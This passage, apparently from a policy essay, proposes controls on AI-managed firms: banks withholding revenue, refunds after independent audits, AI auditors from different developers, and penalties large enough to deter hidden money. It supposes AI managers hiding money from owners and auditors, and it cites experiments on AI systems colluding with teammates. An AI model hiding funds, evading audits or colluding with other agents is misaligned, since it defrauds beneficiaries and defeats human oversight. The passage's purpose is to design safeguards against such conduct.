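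A bank sees the firm's revenue but not its profit, so it might withhold too much. The firm could claim a refund at the end of the year by proving that its profit was lower, and the beneficiaries would receive only what remained. The manager would have to justify its costs to get money back, whereas under an ordinary payout rule the owners have to prove that it paid too little. If a bank withheld 27 and the firm owed only 18, waiting a year for the other 9 would cost the firm 2.7 in lost growth at a 30 percent return. That seems a reasonable cost for a profitable firm, but the wait could ruin one short of cash.

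The refund would depend on an independent audit. The beneficiaries or the state should choose the auditor, because an auditor the manager can dismiss has a reason to please the manager. The auditor could use AI systems from a different developer, and people could check a random sample of transactions against bank records. Vaid's results suggest keeping these systems away from the firm's own agents, although the experiments involved teammates rather than auditors. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the auditor could publish that figure for each firm.

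Auditors will miss some hidden money, so the penalty has to be larger than the amount hidden. If they find a missing 13.5 only one time in five, the firm has to lose at least 67.5 when they do, or hiding the money is profitable on average. At a 30 percent return, the loss should be higher still, because the firm earns money on what it hid until the auditors find it.

Withholding a share of revenue and refunding it after an independent audit is probably the best protection for existing owners, and yearly share issues would extend some of the benefit to everyone else. Both would be easier to introduce while human accountants can still understand the firms' accounts and the firms are too small to resist effectively.
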